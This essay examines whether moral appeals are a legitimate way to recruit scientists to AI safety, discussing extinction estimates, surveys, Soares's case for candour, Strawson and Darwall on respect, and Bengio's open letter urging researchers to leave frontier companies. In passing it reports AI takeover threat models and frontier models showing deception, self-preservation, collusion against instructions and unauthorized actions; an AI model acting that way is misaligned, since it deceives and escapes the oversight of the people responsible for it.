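# Whether moral urgency is a legitimate way to recruit scientists to AI safety

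## What a moral appeal to a scientist consists of

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some people in the field recruit scientists on moral grounds. They tell a researcher that advanced AI could kill everyone, and that someone with the researcher's skills ought to help prevent it. Others object, including some who share the worry. They think this appeal manipulates the scientist, shows too little respect for the scientist's judgment, or drives good people away.

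### Why some researchers think extinction is possible

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in four steps. First, AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Second, AI that far surpasses people will very likely pursue goals. Third, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. Fourth, a system with the wrong goals that outclasses people in science, business and war would be lethal to them. *The Problem* concludes that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds such a system with methods like today's, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it.

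Alignment researchers work on the step about wrong goals, and some openly acknowledge that their progress is limited. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

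Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". In a lecture that Wells quoted in *Driverless* (2026), Christiano described takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, with people about as able to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than predicting extinction. Constantin noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano was speaking for himself and not for the board. Christiano also admitted that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better.

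Hubinger, Marks, Nanda and Christiano all work on safety, so their views are a poor guide to what the average AI researcher thinks. The best-known attempt to measure that is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those figures with the answers of people who came to hear about AI risk at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event began was 50.5%. The wording of the survey question seems to have mattered little. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the group tried four versions, and the median was 5% on three and 10% on the other.

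O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked a different question and got a seemingly opposite answer. In the summer of 2024, they asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, about 3% named existential risk and about 5% named hype. In the whole sample of 4,260, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. Fewer than one in twelve of the researchers they contacted took part, so the percentages are rough.

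These results are compatible, since a researcher can put 5% on extinction and still worry more about disinformation. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that a larger group than the 3% worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Both surveys are old for this field, and opinion may have changed. In a newer survey, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable models, though people can want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction. A recruiter who opens with extinction is probably talking to someone who has heard the claim before, gives it a small but real probability, and worries more about other things.

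### Four things that "moral urgency" runs together

People who argue about moral urgency often mean different things by the phrase. It has at least four meanings, which are easiest to tell apart when one person hears all of them. Suppose Professor Haddad runs a university group that makes language models cheaper to train, and a safety researcher who met her at a conference writes to her.

| Part of the appeal | What the safety researcher writes to Haddad |
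| --- | --- |
| Statement of stakes | "I think there is at least a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." |
| Claim of duty | "You have the skills to help prevent that, so you ought to move your group onto alignment." |
| Claim of blame | "By making these models cheaper to train you are helping to bring it about, and you know it." |
| Time pressure | "We can't wait for you to read up on the arguments. Tell me by Friday whether you're in." |

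A statement of stakes is a claim about how likely and how bad a harm is, and whether it is true does not depend on what Haddad does next. A real example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (the companies that build the most capable models) signed in July. *Pacing the Frontier* says there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and asks the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing it. It accuses nobody and does not tell individual readers to change jobs.

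If a moral appeal is an attempt to change what someone does by giving moral reasons (whether or not it stirs emotion), then a statement of stakes alone is not strictly a moral appeal. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. If Haddad gets an email that contains only the sentence about stakes, from someone she knows is hiring, she will guess that the sender wants her to join the work because of those stakes.

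The claim of duty needs further premises. Haddad can accept the one in ten and still doubt that her group would make any difference, or that alignment research would help most. She can also think she owes more to the students who came to her to work on something else. The safety researcher may well know more about AI risk, but Haddad is likely to know more about her own abilities and obligations. This is one reason a claim of duty can grate where a statement of stakes does not.

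Blame adds the claim that the listener is at fault, either for their present work or for not helping. Haddad might have a duty to help from now on but be at no fault so far, because nobody had ever shown her the argument. Speakers in the real debate rarely separate these claims. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", which combines a claim about the stakes with blame. He then said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly", which only assigns blame. Hubinger, who was still working at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that people there do believe AI could kill everyone, which is a claim about the stakes.

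Time pressure is a demand that the listener decide before having time to check the argument. It is easy to confuse with a short forecast. When Christiano says that the risk is severe over the next six to twelve months, he is stating the stakes, and Haddad could spend a month examining his claim and still have most of that period left. But people who believe short forecasts do tend to grow impatient with checking. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, complained about waiting for a conference to review a paper, saying that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described how someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel: "We can't be standing around writing." To a recruiter who feels that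 way, Haddad's month of reading looks like too long a delay, but she needs it to agree on grounds that she has tested herself.

### Why scientists are a special audience

Most of this would also apply to an appeal to a lawyer or a nurse, but a scientist can evaluate the technical premises and may reach a different conclusion from the recruiter using the same facts. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of new results in mathematics within about a month. According to Constantin, Christiano cites these results among the things that changed his view of how close the danger is. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) grants that the achievements are impressive but denies that they show what the extinction argument needs. He argues that systems that improve parts of their own machinery under human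 direction are radically different from a process of improvement that sustains itself. He asks those who predict such a process to explain how optimizing for a fixed objective could produce a new conceptual framework, as in the step from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. The moral force of a recruiter's email doesn't help determine which of the two men is closer to right.

A moral appeal also touches on what the work means to the person who does it. Haddad has probably spent twenty years becoming known for efficient training. The sentence about blame is formally about the effects of her research, but she could easily hear it as a judgment on her life so far. Klainerman describes young mathematicians who see AI prove theorems and wonder whether their career still makes sense, which suggests how close the tie between a person and their work can be.

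Some scientists would also find it much harder than others to act on the same claim of duty. For a student like Haddad's first-year, changing field may be attractive. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in alignment, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the average PhD stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Haddad has grants to honour and students halfway through their theses. US federal funding agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so she would probably have to turn to private donors, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and counts AI among its main concerns. She also could not train a frontier model at a university, since that takes more than 100,000 specialized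 chips. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that some researchers feel their work counts for less without access to such models.

Scientists are also wary of advocates, and of AI safety advocates in particular. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their reaction to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer had no obvious interest in printing that, since its main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety. Saphra also calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in universities now, and the suspicion may be fading, at least among students, though it has not gone. Klainerman, writing in October 2026, expected Coxon's resignation to set off an "intensely vocal and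 moralizing" movement on the model of climate activism, and he called predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly fault the 2023 survey partly because an organisation with a focus on existential risk ran it. An email telling scientists what they ought to do starts at a disadvantage with an audience that discounts even a questionnaire because of who sent it.

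### Whether an appeal is permissible and whether it works

Whether a moral appeal is legitimate and whether it works are separate questions. If the safety researcher privately puts the risk at 1% but tells Haddad it is 50%, and she changes field, the appeal has worked even though it was a lie. If the researcher instead tells her only what they believe, gives the reasons and invites her to disagree, they have done nothing wrong, even if she deletes the email. People who argue about moral urgency often confuse the two questions. They say, for instance, that guilt-tripping scientists is disrespectful and that it fails anyway, as if one claim supported the other.

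Whether an appeal is permissible depends on how the speaker treats the listener. Critics usually accuse the speaker of manipulation or a lack of epistemic respect. Manipulation is influence that bypasses, misleads or pressures a person's judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Epistemic respect means treating a person as able to weigh the evidence and free to reach another conclusion. What the speaker believed and said is relevant to these accusations, but no survey of researchers could settle them.

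Whether an appeal works is a question of fact, but only once someone has said what counts as working. Haddad might answer the email, sign an open letter, move her group onto alignment, or still be doing useful alignment research five years later, and an appeal that achieves one of these may not achieve the next. An appeal backfires if it leaves its audience less willing to help than no appeal, or a different one, would have. An email that persuades ten scientists to help has backfired if a description of an interesting problem would have persuaded thirty. Backfiring is hard to detect because nobody can see how the same scientists would have responded to a different email.

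Whether moral pressure is wrong and whether it works are related questions. Someone who thinks everyone may die could argue that a little pressure is a small wrong by comparison, but that excuses the pressure only if it works. And a scientist who feels manipulated may stop listening, in which case the disrespect causes the failure. Each of these connections needs its own argument or evidence.

People who disagree about how to recruit scientists mostly take one of three positions. Defenders of direct moral appeals think anyone who sincerely believes in the danger may tell scientists about it and say they ought to help. Critics of moral pressure think a recruiter who relies on guilt, fear or haste wrongs the scientist, even when the scientist joins and is glad of it. Advocates of recruiting through research think good problems and solid results attract scientists, and that moral appeals add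 little or put scientists off.

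## The case for direct moral appeals

Defenders of direct moral appeals cite the size of the stakes, the value of candour, respect for the scientist and a duty to warn. Some of these arguments justify an email telling Professor Haddad how dangerous the recruiter thinks AI is, but fall well short of justifying one that says she ought to move her group onto alignment.

### What one recruit might be worth

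If one more safety researcher lowers the probability of human extinction by one in ten million, the expected number of lives saved is 800 (8 billion people alive today ÷ 10 million). This is an average over all possible outcomes. The recruit makes no difference in almost all of them and saves everyone in one out of ten million. This excludes people not yet born, and those who count future generations get a far larger number. Even without future generations, few people save 800 lives in any other line of work, and a recruiter who believes the figure will find it hard to justify staying quiet for fear of seeming pushy.

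By the same calculation, an email that makes Haddad one percentage point more likely to join saves 8 expected lives, and a clumsy one that makes her one point less likely to join loses 8. So the argument gives recruiters a strong reason to find out which emails work, but it favours moral language only if that proves effective.

Nobody can measure the one in ten million by which a single researcher is supposed to reduce the risk. Surveys and forecasts can inform arguments about the overall risk, but measuring one researcher's effect on it would require comparing the world with her and the world without her. The number can only be estimated from other guesses. If the risk of extinction is 10%, and 10,000 more researchers would together bring it down to 9.9%, then each reduces it by one in ten million on average. If they would bring it down to 9%, each contributes ten times as much, or 8,000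 expected lives. If the field is short of computing power rather than researchers, the next one may contribute almost nothing. The effect could even be negative, since some safety research also makes AI systems more useful and so helps companies go faster. Haddad should also subtract whatever good she would have done in her present field. The calculation shows that a very small effect would be worth having, but it gives her no reason to think she would have one.

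Even if the figure of 800 were reliable, it would not show that Haddad has a duty to join. She could agree that joining would be admirable but deny that she is obliged to do it, as most people deny that they are obliged to give away half their income. Advocates need a further principle, such as the one the philosopher Peter Singer defended in 1972, that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Many effective altruists accept something like it, but many other people find it too demanding. A recruiter who relies on it without saying so is asking Haddad to accept a contested moral theory along with the forecast.

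### Pascal's mugging

Some critics reject any argument that rests on tiny probabilities of huge outcomes. They call this reasoning Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. Pascal is almost sure the stranger is lying, but the stranger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance of getting it makes handing over the wallet a good bet. The critics argue that if this reasoning can justify that, it can justify anything, so something must be wrong with it even if it is hard to say what.

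Advocates usually reply that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this reply in the comments on his essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). One commenter had warned that people hear "there's only a small chance, but it would be terrible" all the time and have learned to tune it out. The commenter had also found that critics of effective altruism widely believe its case for AI safety rests on a small probability, and regard this as a rhetorical trick. Soares answered that hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks the danger is really small, and that people who retreat to "even if the chance is very small" do a lot of damage. He suggested saying instead, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Another commenter objected that Quintin Pope, a well-known sceptic who has written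 about these arguments in detail, had put the risk at around 1%. But even 1% is far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging.

This reply addresses only one of the two probabilities in the calculation. The chance that AI kills everyone may be 10%, but the chance that Haddad's career makes the difference is still one in ten million, so a critic can raise the same objection to that number. The advocate has a better answer than the one Soares gave. Haddad's chance is small because many people share the work, just as one vote is unlikely to decide an election. If ten million voters stay home because they consider voting a kind of mugging, they lose an election they could have won, whereas ten million people who refuse to pay the mugger lose nothing comparable.

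The comparison with voting assumes that the field as a whole can lower the risk, which is disputed even among people who agree about the danger. *The Problem*, which Soares's own institute published, puts its hope in an aggressive policy response. Someone who shares that view could accept every number in the forecast and still think Haddad would do more good by writing to her member of parliament than by retraining her group.

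### Candour

The argument from candour is that a recruiter who thinks AI may kill everyone, but writes to a scientist only about intriguing open problems, is hiding the reason for writing. This argument doesn't depend on a calculation.

Soares has made the most detailed case for talking openly about extinction, though he had politicians in mind more than scientists. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he addresses people who fear superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) but talk in public about job losses, bioterrorism or data centres' water use. He gives four reasons against this. Listeners notice when speakers argue for something they themselves consider secondary, because the argument never quite makes sense. Hiding the real concern is probably unnecessary, since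 frank conversations with officials have gone well. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone building superintelligence. And there may not be time to introduce the real concern gradually.

Most of this applies to Haddad. If she joins because she wants models to cope better with misspelled questions, she will choose her problems accordingly, and she may never get to the ones that worry the recruiter. The claim that frank talk gets a good reception carries over less easily, because Soares's experience comes from a different audience. A recruiter can also be candid without opening with the fear of extinction. If they find the problems fascinating, they can honestly say so first, as long as they don't hide the fear.

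Soares supports his view mainly with reactions to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Among people the two could reach through a distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry, almost everyone thought the issue was important, and most endorsed the book.

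He admits that this evidence is filtered. Cold emails to very famous people got few answers. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of all their attempts, but it soon became disorganised, so nobody can work out a proper success rate. His most important admission for recruiting scientists is that most people who work in AI also declined to comment. They may have had good reasons, such as an employer who would object. But they are the group closest to Haddad, and they gave the blunt message the least visible support. Endorsing a book is also much easier than changing career. The one qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the US Defense Department's AI centre. He doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but still called for prudent precautions. A statement like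 that is a good result for a book, but a scientist persuaded to the same degree might sign an open letter without starting any new research.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid. In his view, politicians took it for an attempt by big companies to shut out their rivals, because nobody who expected everyone to die would respond by asking for annual reports. He concedes that the episode fits both readings. When the endorsements of the book arrived, the friend was surprised by how strong they were, but pointed out that even if courage worked in 2025, it might have failed in 2023.

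Soares uses "courage" to describe what a speaker says, but much of the resistance to his advice comes from people who picture a man shouting. He says that a speaker can name the danger plainly while telling a senator that he is free to disagree and that the two of them can work together on other things. He accepts that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and can cause a backlash. He judges courage by whether someone has named the central problem and said how dire they think it is, which he distinguishes from causing as much alarm as possible. The first sentence of the email to Haddad, which is about the stakes, already meets that standard, and the sentences about blame and Friday don't make the email more candid.

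The best objection in the comments concerned Soares's advice to treat the danger as "obvious". A commenter who had once been criticized for doing this in a talk argued that speakers should distinguish between what the audience already accepts, what it rejects and what it has never considered. People who hear a disputed claim presented as obvious start to wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid. They also find it harder to say that the claim isn't obvious to them and ask for the reasons. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. He was worried about people who put the risk at 90% but become vague when asked, because they fear criticism from people who put it at 25%. That worry about speakers hiding their views is reasonable, but it doesn't address how listeners react when a claim they dispute is called obvious.

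The objection has more force with scientists. Soares also suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that the Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't. A politician may have no answer, but Klainerman, the mathematician who disputes that recent AI results support the extinction argument, has one, and Haddad might too. The question is a good one if the recruiter really wants to hear the answer. A recruiter who uses it to end the discussion is asking a scientist to defer to other scientists on a matter she can examine.

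Two other commenters made suggestions that would improve most recruiting emails. One, who doesn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, said that a person can be just as direct about a more modest view, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it. A recruiter who puts the risk at 5% can say so without repeating someone else's estimate of 90%. The other commenter noticed that Soares's bad examples began with phrases like "we can all agree", while his good ones were all about what "I" think, which leaves the listener free to disagree.

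### Respect

Some defenders believe that moral appeals show scientists respect, though critics say they show too little. These defenders can draw on two works of moral philosophy, neither of which is about AI.

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson described two attitudes people can take towards each other. In the participant attitude, I deal with you as someone whose goodwill matters to me, so I may feel grateful to you, resent you or forgive you. In the objective attitude, I see you as someone to manage, treat or train. People take the objective attitude towards small children and the severely deranged, and they can take it towards anyone for a while, perhaps as policy or as a rest from the strain of involvement. Strawson thought that if I take a wholly objective attitude towards someone, I can negotiate with them but can't really reason or quarrel with them.

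Imagine two recruiters. One tells Haddad that she ought to help, and that he would think less of her if she saw the force of the argument and did nothing. The other has read that researchers dislike moral language. He invites her to a workshop, seats her beside two people she admires and waits for her interests to drift, without ever mentioning what he wants or why. Most people would rather have dinner with the second. But the first has treated her as a responsible adult. He may be wrong, and she can tell him so. She can't answer the second recruiter, because he hasn't said anything to her that she could answer. (Someone who invites her to the same workshop and explains why is not managing her at all.)

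Stephen Darwall developed the idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If a man is standing on your foot, you could try to make him see that your pain is bad, which would give him the same kind of reason to move that any bystander has to help. Or you could demand, as the person whose foot it is, that he get off. That gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make the demand. Darwall argues that when you address a demand to someone, rather than shove them, you assume that they can recognize its authority and act on it freely, and you make yourself answerable to them in turn. On this account, appealing to Haddad's duty shows a respect that a shove, a bribe or a carefully arranged dinner does not.

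One weakness of applying this argument to recruitment is that Haddad may not be standing on anyone's foot. If making models cheaper to train really endangers everybody, then everybody has the authority to object. But the recruiter mostly wants her to take up new work, which is more like asking a passer-by to help push a car. The passer-by might owe some help, but the driver can't demand it as forcefully as someone can demand that you get off their foot, and certainly can't demand twenty years of it.

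The other weakness is that the argument from respect fits badly with the argument from stakes. Darwall took from Strawson the point that good consequences are the wrong kind of reason for holding someone responsible, because whether a person deserves blame depends on what they have done. So a recruiter who blames Haddad because blame works, and because each percentage point is worth 8 expected lives, has gone back to managing her, but in moral language. Strawson also noted that we drop our resentment when we learn that someone didn't know what they were doing. If nobody had shown Haddad the argument, respecting her as a responsible person includes accepting her ignorance as an excuse. The argument from respect therefore justifies a recruiter in saying what they sincerely think she owes and listening to her answer. Whether enormous stakes could excuse anything beyond that is a separate dispute.

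### Warning people before anyone is sure

Scientists learn not to announce things they can't establish, so a warning about human extinction looks to many of them like a lapse of professional standards. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, tried to answer this objection in 2023, the year he changed his own mind about the danger. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he takes up an observation by the governance researcher Allan Dafoe that caution in scientific inquiry is very different from caution in making decisions.

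His illustration is a disagreement between two physicists in 1939, when it was uncertain whether uranium could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Szilard later recalled their colleague Isidor Rabi telling Fermi that 10% is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it, and asking him to think of a patient with pneumonia who hears those odds from a doctor.

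Fermi and Szilard could have agreed about the evidence and still differed, because Fermi wanted to avoid claiming more than he could show and Szilard wanted to avoid being unprepared. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a precaution is worth taking when the loss it would prevent is more than ten times as large as the burden of taking it. A scientist can therefore say both that an event is unlikely and that we should act as if it were coming. For this reason, we can't infer much about what AI researchers should do from their median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey.

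Szilard had guessed right about the physics, and Fermi himself led the team that produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. Szilard had urged other physicists to keep their results secret, but a French group published anyway. He also helped write the letter, signed by Einstein, warning President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. The German effort never came near success, but the letter helped start the American project that built the first bomb, which shows that even a sincere and well-founded warning can speed up the development of what it warns about.

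Something similar may have happened in AI. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, says that Anthropic began from the sincere premise that it would be better if the people developing the most powerful AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh, who joined the company in 2024 and led a research infrastructure team, left partly because of doubts that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. If a scientist hears a warning and then joins a frontier AI company to make it safer, the warning's value depends on whether those doubts are justified.

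The duty to warn is a good argument for stating the stakes, but it doesn't justify much more. Rabi's doctor must tell the patient about the pneumonia but should not tell the patient to become a lung specialist. Advocates would say that Haddad is more like a doctor on an aeroplane where another passenger has collapsed, since she has a rare skill that people urgently need. The comparison has some force, but the doctor gives up an hour and knows what to do, whereas Haddad would give up her field for a problem she may not be able to solve.

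Bengio also wrote that scientists should not make claims they can't support, and that both certainty of doom and ridicule of the danger as science fiction are incompatible with an open mind. He thought cognitive biases probably still affected some people's thinking, including his own. Someone who is nearly certain of doom, as Soares seems to be, can satisfy both men only by saying so plainly and treating that view as one the listener might correct.

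### Bengio's letter to the researchers he trained

On 8 October 2026 Transformer published an open letter, Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In it, Bengio makes a direct moral appeal to the researchers he trained and to those who trained on his work. Few recruiters have the standing to make such an appeal. A former supervisor can appeal to someone's conscience where a stranger would seem impertinent, though some of his readers may also find it harder to tell him he is wrong.

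Bengio starts by confessing that his own work helped bring about the present danger and that for years he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could carry on. He calls this motivated reasoning. Under the four-part division, the confession is a claim of blame, and he is blaming himself. That makes it much easier to hear than the sentence in which Haddad's correspondent accuses her of knowingly doing harm. It is also evidence, because he can report from his own experience how a capable and well-meaning researcher avoided an argument for years.

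But readers will see that Bengio's description of himself could fit them. Someone at OpenAI who thinks the risks are manageable learns that Bengio once thought so too and now regards his reasons as excuses. His account explains why a person might hold that belief, but it does not show that the belief is false. A critic could make the same kind of argument against Bengio, suggesting that a man who regrets his life's work has a motive to exaggerate the harm it will do. In 2023 Bengio asked people on both sides to look for the emotions behind their certainty, but in the letter he confesses only to the bias that makes people complacent.

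Bengio describes the stakes without giving a probability. He says that AI threatens "our societies and the fabric of human experience itself", that agents have colluded with one another against explicit instructions, and that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, the last claim makes the expected-lives calculation unnecessary, since any risk would be too much. It is also stronger than his argument needs. If careful people leave a company that carries on without them, their leaving may also carry some risk of catastrophe, and a rule that forbids every risk doesn't help them choose between staying and leaving. Readers could check more of the letter's argument if he had said how large he thinks the danger is and how much of it their departure would remove.

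Bengio then writes that he does not mean to judge those who stay, and he acknowledges that they have real reasons, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He asks them for "something smaller, and harder", which is to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink. In his view, safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of shipping the next model. Up to this point, a reader who reflected honestly and decided to stay would have done everything he asked.

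Bengio directs his blame at the chief executives. He had just briefed the UN Security Council, where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches that he found very similar to his own. He quotes Altman's remark that "We have a choice in front of us" and says that the heads of the companies do not act as if they believe it. He rejects their argument that a rival, or China, would otherwise get there first. Yet he also says that every one of "us" has had a choice for many years, which extends the responsibility to the people who work for the executives.

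Bengio uses a remark by Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic in September, in the same way. Coxon said his colleagues were almost resigned to the race and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as they could. This comes close to Strawson's objective attitude, because it explains their conduct by a mood. Bengio turns the remark back into an appeal by insisting that they can choose. But a researcher who stayed after careful thought and feels no resignation will not recognize themselves in Coxon's description.

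Bengio then tells his readers that if they "truly prioritize safety" it is time for them to leave frontier AI companies. This asserts a duty, which goes much further than asking them to reflect, and it is hard to reconcile with his refusal to judge. A reader who stays can conclude that Bengio is mistaken, that they don't truly prioritize safety, or that they do but are failing to act on it, and the last two are faults in the reader. The main problem is the word "truly", which turns a disagreement about strategy into a doubt about sincerity. Bengio could have made the same request without that implication by writing "I think you would do more good elsewhere."

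The letter contains little time pressure in the strict sense. Bengio says time is short and he doesn't expect adequate regulation soon enough, but he sets no deadline and asks readers to reflect first.

Bengio also wants to hire researchers. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that won't scheme and will respect human safety instructions. He tells his readers that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to the work, that he has a plan to secure billions more, and that LawZero and groups like it lack time "and people like you". So he is asking researchers to leave organizations that compete with his for staff. He discloses this in the letter, as an honest recruiter should, and the companies have a much larger financial interest in persuading the same people to stay.

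Bengio's interest in recruiting for LawZero should count against some of his claims more than others. In *Introducing LawZero* he explained that he started the organization because frontier models already showed signs of deception, hacking and self-preservation, and because he wanted to put safety ahead of commercial aims. His alarm came before LawZero, so there is little reason to suspect he invented it to fill posts. His estimate of what a recruit could achieve there deserves more suspicion, because founders tend to overrate their own projects and critics of his technical approach fear it will arrive too late to matter. The letter's case depends on this estimate being right, since leaving a company does little good unless there is somewhere better to go.

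Joe Benton, who had nothing to gain from LawZero, reached a similar conclusion a month before Bengio. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little effort on safety, and that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any human. He was moving to METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. His example supports Bengio's view that safety researchers can have good reasons to leave, and it shows that someone can share this view without concluding that they should join LawZero.

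### What those who stayed could answer

No safety researcher at a frontier company appears to have published a direct reply to Bengio's letter. That silence is hard to interpret. Some readers may have agreed and quietly left their companies, others may have disagreed but seen no benefit in publicly arguing with an admired teacher, and employers may have preferred that their researchers say nothing.

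Many of them clearly share his fears. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction above 10%, backed Coxon's warning and remained at Anthropic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had even moved in the opposite direction to the one Bengio recommends. Carlsmith (2025) recounts in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, at the beginning of 2019 and came to lead a team that examined whether powerful AI would arrive soon, develop fast, have big effects and turn out badly. He left at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He moved almost a year before the letter, so his move can't be an answer to it. But it is a problem for the phrase "truly prioritize safety", which would have to exclude a man who had spent nearly seven years on the subject.

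Others have tried to change the companies' course while working for them. *Pacing the Frontier*, the staff letter of July 2026, is the largest such attempt, and more than 1,300 employees had signed it by September. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter does not call for a slowdown now, and Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague. According to Nolan's report for Fortune, the letter was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models. A researcher who stayed could cite the pauses as proof that insiders have influence, but Bengio could reply that they don't have enough, since both companies were reportedly also working on new and more powerful models.

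The expected-lives calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a safety researcher would lower the risk of extinction by three in ten million at Anthropic and by one in ten million at LawZero. Then each such researcher whom Bengio persuades to move would mean 1,600 more expected deaths. If the two numbers were reversed, each move would mean 1,600 fewer. Nobody can measure either number, and moral seriousness doesn't help to decide which is larger, because both sides are morally serious.

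Zarkesh argues against the reasoning of the people who stay while granting their good intentions, which Bengio's letter mostly does not do. If employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier to justify each compromise on safety that keeps it at the frontier. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case anyone seemed to need before the company would risk falling behind. Current staff are in a good position to say whether this is true, and they can consider it without first having to defend their sincerity.

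## The case that moral pressure wrongs the person recruited

A critic of moral pressure can accept every forecast in Bengio's letter and still call the word "truly" manipulative. Whether that charge is fair depends partly on whose account of manipulation one uses, and each account leads to a different judgment of the sentences in the email to Professor Haddad.

### Three accounts of manipulation

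Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised March 2026) sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups. They all try to describe influence that lies somewhere between giving people reasons and forcing them.

Some theorists hold that a manipulator gets around the target's reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, called this the dominant view and questioned it. The pure case would be a subliminal message that makes you buy a drink without considering whether you want one. Taken literally, the account covers almost nothing that people do to each other, so its defenders loosen it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. But a guilt trip is hard to miss, and most people would call it manipulative.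 If defenders widen the account to cover every non-rational influence, they must also condemn graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. Gorin later proposed that a manipulator deliberately uses influence that fails to track reasons, though the target may still be reasoning well.

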